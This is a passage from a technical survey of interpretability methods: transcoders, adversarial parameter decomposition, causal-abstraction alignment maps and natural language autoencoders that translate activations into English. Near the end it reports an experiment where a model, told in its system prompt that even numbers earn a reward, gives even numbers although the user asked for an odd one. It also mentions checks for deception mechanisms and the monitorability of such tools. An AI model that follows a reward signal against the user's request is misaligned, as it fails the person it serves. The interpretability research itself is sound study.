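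The survey recommends that, until better tests exist, researchers state exactly what they searched. For example, they might report finding no deception mechanism among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that none exists. The survey also recommends adding behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke failures and, where possible, formal verification.

Lange and colleagues suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, but they haven't tested this. Another reader tried a similar change on a Qwen model and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

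### Why researchers still use simplified models

Researchers can test a mechanism found in a simplified model by intervening on the original, which can reveal that the proposed mechanism is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore treats a diagram from a replacement model as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

According to Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method for open models and reproduced many of its original findings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy neurons Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

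Transcoders also have an advantage over SAEs because they have to reproduce what a layer does, not just its activations. On the test transformer with known vectors, *Sparse Transformer* reports that a transcoder matched the true vectors better than an SAE and had a lower normalised squared error (0.01 versus 0.038).

Even without error terms, replacement models can preserve much of the original model's behavior. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders. The resulting pictures kept the same overall composition, objects and style, but differed in fine details such as textures and sharp edges. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. That result is good support for the study's conclusions about those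 prompts, but not for using the replacement on other text.

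## Splitting a language model's weights into simple parts

A transcoder can misdescribe a network because it is a separate network with its own weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into simpler parts. Any selection of these parts is still a set of weights that the original architecture could run, so the description can't use operations the network lacks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose all the attention and MLP layers of a small language model.

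### Rank-one parts and a remainder

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another, Wx. VPD writes the matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it computes v·x, which measures how much of the direction v the input contains, and outputs u multiplied by that amount. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so it can have separate parts for concepts in superposition. The remainder, Δ, is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts.

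VPD also trains a second network to give every part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that weakening or removing the part there should leave the model's output unchanged, and 1 means that the part has to stay. The second network is a transformer that reads the activations from all layers at once and, unlike the language model, can see later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. The reported sparsity of the decomposition doesn't count these weights, although a reader needs the network to tell which parts matter in a new text. A network this large could hide a lot of information, so the value of the decomposition depends on how strictly the researchers test the importances.

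### Two parts that cancel

A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once can miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose part A adds 5 to the model's score for a word, part B subtracts 5, and the rest of the model contributes 2, so the score is 2. Removing both A and B leaves the score at 2, so the test would let someone label both unimportant. But removing A alone changes the score to −3, and halving A changes it to −0.5. The model is using both parts, and anyone who trusted the labels would wrongly expect editing A to have little effect.

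VPD therefore requires the output to stay about the same under every combination of full and partial removals. It multiplies each part by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where g is the part's importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength, independently of the others, so A and B can't both count as unimportant.

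The weaker test would also accept a worthless decomposition that is just a lookup table. It would have a separate part for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text, and one last part to make the total equal the original weights. Only one part would be important at a time, and the outputs would match perfectly. This decomposition fails VPD's test because that test can also switch on parts built for other texts, which ruin the output.

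Passing the stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the model's behaviour on one text and another set accounts for its behaviour on a second, a model with both sets should still behave correctly on both texts.

### What the training penalises

Nobody can run every combination of removals, so VPD samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for damaging ones. VPD's loss has five terms.

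| Term | What it penalises | Property it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the output when r is random | Mechanistic faithfulness on average |
| Optimised ablation | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses r to do the most damage | Mechanistic faithfulness in bad cases |
| Importance | The total importance of all parts at each token | Few parts per token |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens | Simple parts |
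| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | Parts that add up to the original weights |

The frequency term discourages a single rank-one part from combining two unrelated jobs that the model does at different times. Suppose such a part is important on 500 tokens in a batch, and splitting it would give two parts that are important on 250 tokens each. The total importance is 500 either way, so the importance term doesn't favor splitting. The frequency term penalizes each part by s log₂(1 + s), where s is its total importance over the batch. Splitting lowers the total penalty from about 4,484 to 3,986.

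Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a part used more often has to be stated more precisely, because any error in it does damage more often. They also say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

### Results on a four-layer model

The language model had four layers and 67 million weights, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers decomposed 24 matrices containing 28 million of those weights, but not the embedding table. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token.

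Specifying 205 parts out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits per token. Each MLP part consists of 3,840 numbers and each attention part of 1,536, so the live parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. VPD therefore reduces how much a person has to look at to understand one token, but it doesn't compress the model.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder.

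| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A reader will look only at the important parts, so the last four rows are the relevant ones. Those parts predict text about as well as the original model did after roughly a tenth of its training. The figure for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary is similar, but that dictionary covered only one layer, whereas VPD replaces nearly the whole model. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both language models used their training compute about equally efficiently, and because a four-layer model is probably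 much easier to describe than GPT-4.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that training directly for good scores in those four rows would have been trivial and would have proved nothing, because a decomposition can score well there without capturing the model's computation.

### Optimised ablation as a test

A better test uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Weakening some combinations of these parts can therefore make the model far worse than random guessing.

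Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to survive every such attack. Worst-case noise is a problem here, as it was for compact proofs. If 10,000 unused parts each randomly raise or lower a score by 0.01, their combined effect is typically about 1, but an optimiser that removes all the parts that lower the score can raise it by about 50. Complete robustness would therefore require counting all 10,000 parts as important.

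When they measure robustness, they therefore make the optimiser use the same masks for every text in a batch, so that it can't tune the masks to the noise in one text. They also propose, as a practical standard, that the decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to want. For example, someone might remove the parts a model uses for biology and expect its other behaviour to stay the same.

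This argument is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the results. The divergences of 25 and 40 come from masks that were already shared across 128 texts, so at least some of the damage probably reflects systematic faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but say they don't know how much is enough.

### Six parts or 150

The choice of test can change the explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction when all the others are removed, and found that six were enough. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost", namely that a princess is female. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

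With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also give the right answer for "The lady lost". But the original model gave "her" a lower probability, so the increase is an error. When an optimiser set how much of the other parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts promote "her" but can't counteract the other parts when those promote other words.

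When the set also had to work under optimised ablations, the search kept 150 parts. The probability of "her" under these ablations was 0.443, so even this set was incomplete. The researchers traced its two main pathways, which contain the same six parts, but didn't try to explain the other 144. One of the six also responds to scientific text, among other things, so it isn't specific to femaleness.

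The figure of 150 may be too high. With only one prompt, the optimiser can't share its masks across many texts, so it may exploit noise. The researchers tried to limit this risk by letting it control only the parts that were important somewhere in the prompt.

A second example gives better evidence for the stricter test, which uses optimised ablations. After "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention parts in the second layer cut this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the researchers' simplified version left the probability visibly unchanged, near 1, when only the important parts were running. Under optimised ablations, the probability fell to 0.021, so only this test showed how much the original model depended on those parts.

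In a forum post announcing the work, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the team wrote that such results cast some doubt on most of the small subnetworks other researchers have extracted from models. Those researchers usually removed parts at random or removed as many as they could without changing the output.

### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs at once, either with VPD's important parts or with transcoders. With the same number of active elements, VPD raised the loss less under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, while they had trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match the activations at each layer. When they trained transcoders to preserve the output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18,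 compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

VPD was more consistent, however. Some transcoders had trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier layers. Both kinds failed when the researchers swapped the conditions. The first raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 and the second by 1.6 to 2.2, while VPD's figures barely changed. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work about equally well in both conditions, so these had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes.

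The researchers also report that VPD doesn't split features, which would mean replacing one general part with several narrow ones when it has room for more. Their best evidence is that the number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they allowed eight times as many. By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

A second, weaker piece of evidence is that only 2.7% of the parts in a small VPD decomposition had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 57% of transcoder features. It is weaker because VPD's parts often have no close match at all. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between a part's writing direction and that of its best match in another run was only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. The researchers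 suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of parts is one possible description of the network rather than an inventory of its mechanisms.

VPD can also describe attention, which transcoders leave out. In the second layer, it found one part that helps compute queries and another that helps compute keys. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect.

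Both parts are important on more than 96% of tokens. In the comments on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a member of the team acknowledged that the method would struggle to separate many mechanisms in the same layer if the model used them all on every token. The pattern of importances would not distinguish them.

### Rewriting a part by hand

If a part really does what its description claims, editing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one MLP matrix that become active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on the same characters elsewhere. They chose one of the six and changed what it writes, leaving what it reads alone. If v is the direction it reads, u the direction it used to write and u′ the new one, the edited matrix is

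W′ = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ.

They pointed u′ toward the letter "o" so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked without further training. This is good evidence that the part detects emoticons, because a part that also responded to other uses of a colon would have put an "o" after those colons too.

The researchers compared the edit with adapters trained to do the same job. An adapter trained on only ten examples changed text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but it changed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, the adapter did better in both places. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, so the experiment supports the description of one part but doesn't show that most parts are this easy to edit.

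### Larger models

The team announced that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) later got less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*, where they applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD.

They used two tests. In the first, a language model was given four texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. In the second, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others. They then divided this figure by the same figure for removing an equal number of random parts, so a score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

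| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were about as coherent as random collections of text, and removing them was no more precise than removing parts at random. But in the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's parts roughly as coherent as ordinary transcoder features, after excluding parts with very low importance.

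Poor tuning might explain some of the difference. Cao and colleagues gave the importance term the same strength in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say its strength usually needs adjusting for each model. But Cao and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the strength automatically and one that ignored low importances, and neither changed their conclusions.

ASPD learns a sparse code for the model's activations, much as an SAE does, and uses each feature to switch one part on or off. It also trains the parts to reproduce the weight matrix's output, so it doesn't have to infer their roles from the model's final predictions. But it drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that ablating the unimportant parts preserves the output. Cao and colleagues tested these requirements and found that they had mixed or harmful effects on readability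 and editing. ASPD's parts are therefore easier to read and edit than VPD's, but its training doesn't rule out parts that cancel each other out or that each memorise a narrow set of inputs.

### Which description should be short

VPD searches for a short list of the weights a model uses on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this is a stand-in for their goal, a short description of the computation those weights perform.

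In an invented example, two parts each add 1 to the input of a neuron that outputs ReLU(input − 1.5). The neuron outputs 0 if only one part is active and 0.5 if both are, so it detects when both are active. A list of important parts would include both, but not this rule. A real MLP part can affect thousands of neurons, so a short list of parts could hide a very complicated computation. The researchers' diagrams for single prompts have the same limitation, since they show how strongly one part influences another but not by what rule. A preliminary check suggested that most parts in an MLP interact with few others, though the researchers call their measure crude.

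Even for the list of parts, there is more than one length to minimise. The researchers sometimes group parts that tend to be important together, and choose the groups by minimising

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of rank-one parts in group i. The first term measures the description length needed to name the active groups throughout a dataset. The second measures the length needed to describe their contents to someone who wants to understand one token, and α sets the weight of this second term.

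With 10,000 groups, naming one takes about 13.3 bits. Suppose two single parts are each important on 100 tokens, 50 of which they share. Merging them reduces the number of times they have to be named from 200 to 150, which saves about 664 bits. But someone studying a single token then has to examine both parts even when only one is relevant, which adds 100α to the total. Merging is worthwhile if α is below about 6.6, so the best grouping depends on whether the reader wants to understand one prediction or the whole dataset.

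Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure for the whole model that also counts the connections between parts. Their compositional description length is the sum of three costs:

- the cost of the wiring diagram that shows how the parts fit together;
- the cost of stating what each part computes;
- the cost of translating those computations into terms that a person understands.

They prove that this sum is at least the length of the shortest equivalent explanation, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on that length.

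The paper's worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. As a single matrix, the classifier has 256 weights and three diagram elements, so it takes 2,096 bits. A version that sends some inputs through a shared intermediate step takes 1,824 bits. Disconnecting that step from the colour scores, which can be computed without it, reduces the total to 1,744 bits and also separates the two tasks. These totals count only the weights and the diagram.

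By the same accounting, VPD doesn't clearly shorten the description of the four-layer model. Its parts contain about as many numbers as the original matrices, and they need far more wiring. The decomposition is an improvement only if it lowers the third quantity by more than it adds to the other two, and nobody has a good way to measure that third quantity. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that assigns shorter descriptions to structures people find easy to understand. This guarantees clearer explanations only if the code ranks structures by how easy they are to understand.

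Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active parts. The full list would be about as long as a novel, but it wouldn't describe how the parts interact.

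## Why an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm to any network

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights and looks for a description. Many researchers instead start with a short algorithm that could solve the task, then look for its variables inside the network. This requires a mapping that translates activations into values of those variables, and the mapping can be far more complicated than the algorithm.

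### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network's internal steps. Its main test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but overwrite part of its state with the values from another input, the source. They also run the algorithm on the base, setting the matching variable to its value on the source. If the algorithm describes the network, both should give the same output after every such swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

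Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and answers "yes" if both variables are 1.

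Suppose h₁ corresponds to the variable for x₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm changes that variable from 0 to 1 and outputs "yes". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "no". Their outputs differ on only this one of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%.

The network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. The disagreement arises because its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes both of them into h₁. Rotating back gives

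y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which are just x₁ and x₂. If researchers swap y₁ instead of h₁, all 16 outputs agree.

This rotation is one alignment map, a reversible function φ that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. To make a swap, researchers apply φ to both states, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, apply the inverse φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method that learns the rotation. They tested it on hierarchical equality, a task in which the network takes four objects and computes (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. With a learned rotation, an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results scored 100%.

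### The theorem and its premises

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
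2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The researchers proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this condition, assuming unlimited numerical precision.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce practically all their tokens.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
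5. The network solves the task on all ordinary inputs.

The proof makes φ act like a lookup table. A real number can have unlimited digits, so φ can make each coordinate a label that identifies the whole input. After a swap, some coordinates carry the source's label and the others carry the base's. The network never produces such a combination without a swap, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any state. The algorithm determines the correct output, and by the third premise some state produces it. Infinitely many states do, so each combination can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

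An invented rival algorithm for the small network above illustrates this. The rival checks whether the two inputs are equal, then answers "yes" if they are equal and x₁ is 1. It is right on all four input pairs. Let φ relabel the network's states for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and let the first new coordinate stand for the rival's equality variable.

Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). The source's inputs are equal and the base's x₁ is 1, so the rival outputs "yes" after the swap. In the network, the swap produces the combination (1, 3). If φ⁻¹ sends this to h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 1.3, the total is 2.0 and the network also outputs "yes". Twelve entries of this kind, one for each ordered pair of different inputs, give the rival an accuracy of 100%. But the network never checks whether its inputs are equal, because the person who filled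 in the table did that.

### What trained mappings can fit

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map. The simplest assigns groups of neurons to variables, the linear kind rotates or reflects the activations, and the nonlinear kind is a small reversible neural network.

Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm they knew. The task presents three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. Algorithm A checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either is true. Algorithm B checks whether the middle pair matches, then whether either outer pair does, and answers "yes" if both are true. The researchers trained each network to use one of the algorithms by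 including swaps in its training, a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The table shows the approximate accuracy at the layer trained to store the variables.

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Neuron groups or linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | 100% |
| A | B | 75% | nearly 100% |
| B | B | 100% | 100% |
| B | A | 65% | 100% |

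The simpler maps revealed which algorithm each network used, and the nonlinear map hid it.

On hierarchical equality, the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer, which was the last, while nonlinear maps were almost perfect in every layer. Nonlinear maps also scored more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But all three kinds of map scored about 50%, the same as guessing, for an algorithm that stores the first object and does all the comparing at the end. A nonlinear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million its training accuracy never got above 55%. The map was probably too small to hold the table that the proof describes.

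The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a nonlinear map, it scored 100% on untrained models of every size.

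An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem's fifth premise fails here. The score can still be perfect because it counts only runs that include a swap, and in those runs the map can supply the right answer.

For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became good enough later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's and came close to 100% only at the end. The complexity of the map needed was therefore a better indicator of what the model had learned than the best score any map achieved.

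### Counting the mapping

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but powerful nonlinear maps can find algorithms that the network doesn't use. Researchers have no agreed rule for how complex a map may be.

In a lossy summary, the map is part of the decoder. By the logic of minimum description length, the total should be

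L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(outputs the algorithm gets wrong).

In the small network, the original algorithm needs a map with one number, the angle of rotation. The rival algorithm is about as short, but its map needs a table with 12 entries. The same kind of table for 1,000 inputs would need 999,000 entries.

A linear map can also take many numbers to specify. Pythia-410M has 1,024 activations per token at each layer, and the researchers swapped half of the coordinates. Choosing a 512-dimensional half of that space takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, even though the algorithm fits on one line. That is still tiny compared with the model, but the algorithm's length alone is a poor measure of how much information the whole description, including the map, contains.

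Where counting bits is impractical, researchers can at least apply the same kind of map to an untrained network and to an algorithm they know is wrong. A high score means little if these controls score just as well. Researchers had a similar debate earlier about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations, because a powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself. They proposed remedies such as controlling for memorisation and measuring a probe's description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues these never settled the debate. The problem also applies to language models that translate activations into English, since these are much larger mappings than any tested here.

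### Allowing only linear maps

Linear maps did well in the experiments above, and one plausible reason to prefer them is that later layers can easily read information stored in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables nonlinearly. But they cited small recurrent networks that do, using a number's size to record a symbol's position in a sequence. Allowing only linear maps would hide such mechanisms.

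Linear maps can also make a network appear to have a mechanism it lacks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model whose value, g, is −1 when a sentence's subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let s be the value along a direction that makes the next verb plural when s is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", s is −1.

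Suppose g represents gender and s represents grammatical number. A linear map can use g and s − g as its coordinates. With made-up numbers, "the man" has g = −1 and s − g = 0. If an experimenter swaps in g = 1 from "the woman" and leaves the other coordinate at 0, reversing the map gives s = 0 + 1 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The experimenter could conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", when the map created that connection.

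The researchers proved that an invertible linear map can join unrelated directions like this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found a realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B, which might plausibly store a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64. Replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable using rotations, but swaps worked well after they allowed a general linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also use the same information about carrying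 to change sums by amounts other than 10, which no carrying mechanism would do.

### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of memorisation, so it should fail on inputs that weren't used to build it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by using different names in the training and test sentences. Even complex maps failed for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The nonlinear map remained perfectly accurate for the trained model, and the linear map was still fairly accurate.

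There is also evidence that mechanisms found through swaps can help predict behaviour in new situations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, predictions based on variables with a causal role were better than those based on features chosen without regard to cause. But they used only linear maps, so their result doesn't show that testing on new inputs would make nonlinear maps safe.

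It is hard to decide how much the test inputs must differ from the training inputs. The perfect scores on untrained models came from sentences outside the training set, and the problem appeared only when the test used new names. In the experiment with algorithms A and B, nonlinear maps for the wrong algorithm also worked on new inputs of the same kind. Harder tests might have distinguished the two algorithms, but passing such a test shows only that the map works on the kinds of input in that test.

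### Asking what the mapping explains

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They separate implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, because an experimenter can use the mapping to control the network. But people usually also want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training. They argue that this requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to states that are native to how the network works.

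On one account, for an internal state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In hierarchical equality, for example, two slightly different objects might put the network into the state that normally means "these match". If this leads to the wrong answer, we can say that the network misrepresented the pair.

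These conditions help specify what a good mapping should find, but the mapping's complexity still needs a limit. On this account, what a state represents depends largely on its causal role, and researchers use the mapping to identify that role. The authors recognise that an overly flexible mapping can therefore produce false representations as well as false algorithms. Swaps can't establish that the network uses the information either, because the invented link between gender and verbs could pass that test.

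Even calling a state wrong involves a judgement about complexity. A more complicated algorithm could include the network's mistake as one of its rules and match the network exactly. To call it a mistake, researchers have to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit, so they need some way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on mappings to vary between systems and tasks. That is probably true, but it gives little guidance for studying a new network whose way of storing information is unknown.

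## Describing activations in plain English

The most flexible mappings that researchers now use to read activations are whole language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. They used it to study Claude, the company's family of language models. Anyone can read the output, but a large share of its claims are false.

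### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. Both start as copies of the target, the model that researchers want to study. The verbalizer receives one of the target's activations in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

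‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the text doesn't have to record its size.

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because its output is a string of words, which can't change smoothly as its weights change. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

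This loss doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. For the warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the summary.

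The warm start typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style of the summaries. Claude writes those summaries without seeing the activations, so they are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

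Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method that uses the same round trip, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something like it in 2023.

### How short the text is

One of the released NLAs is for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 57,344 bits. An explanation of up to 150 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 152,000, takes up at most 150 × log₂ 152,000, or about 2,600 bits. The explanation is therefore at least 22 times smaller than the activation.

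It conveys even less information than that, because English is predictable. If a good compressor needed 4 bits per token, 150 tokens would take 600 bits. The verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, and random choices carry no information about the activation.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained this NLA and reached an FVE of about 0.75. Describing 3,584 independent numbers of equal variance that accurately would take 3,584 bits, by the Gaussian formula near the start. The text uses fewer bits because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

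The decoder for Qwen2.5-7B activations keeps 21 of the model's 28 layers, which contain roughly 5 billion weights, or about 87 billion bits. Each description saves nearly 55,000 bits, so it would take about 1.6 million activations to offset the size of the decoder. Someone who already has Qwen2.5-7B would need only the changes that training made to it, which might take far fewer bits.

FVE measures what the reconstructor gets out of the text, and a human reader may get something else.

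### Evidence that the text carries meaning

Some of the best evidence comes from editing explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two results. They then altered the model's own activation at the line break:

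h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the time the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on the smaller Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

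Adding a vector related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't add the word "odd". But the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

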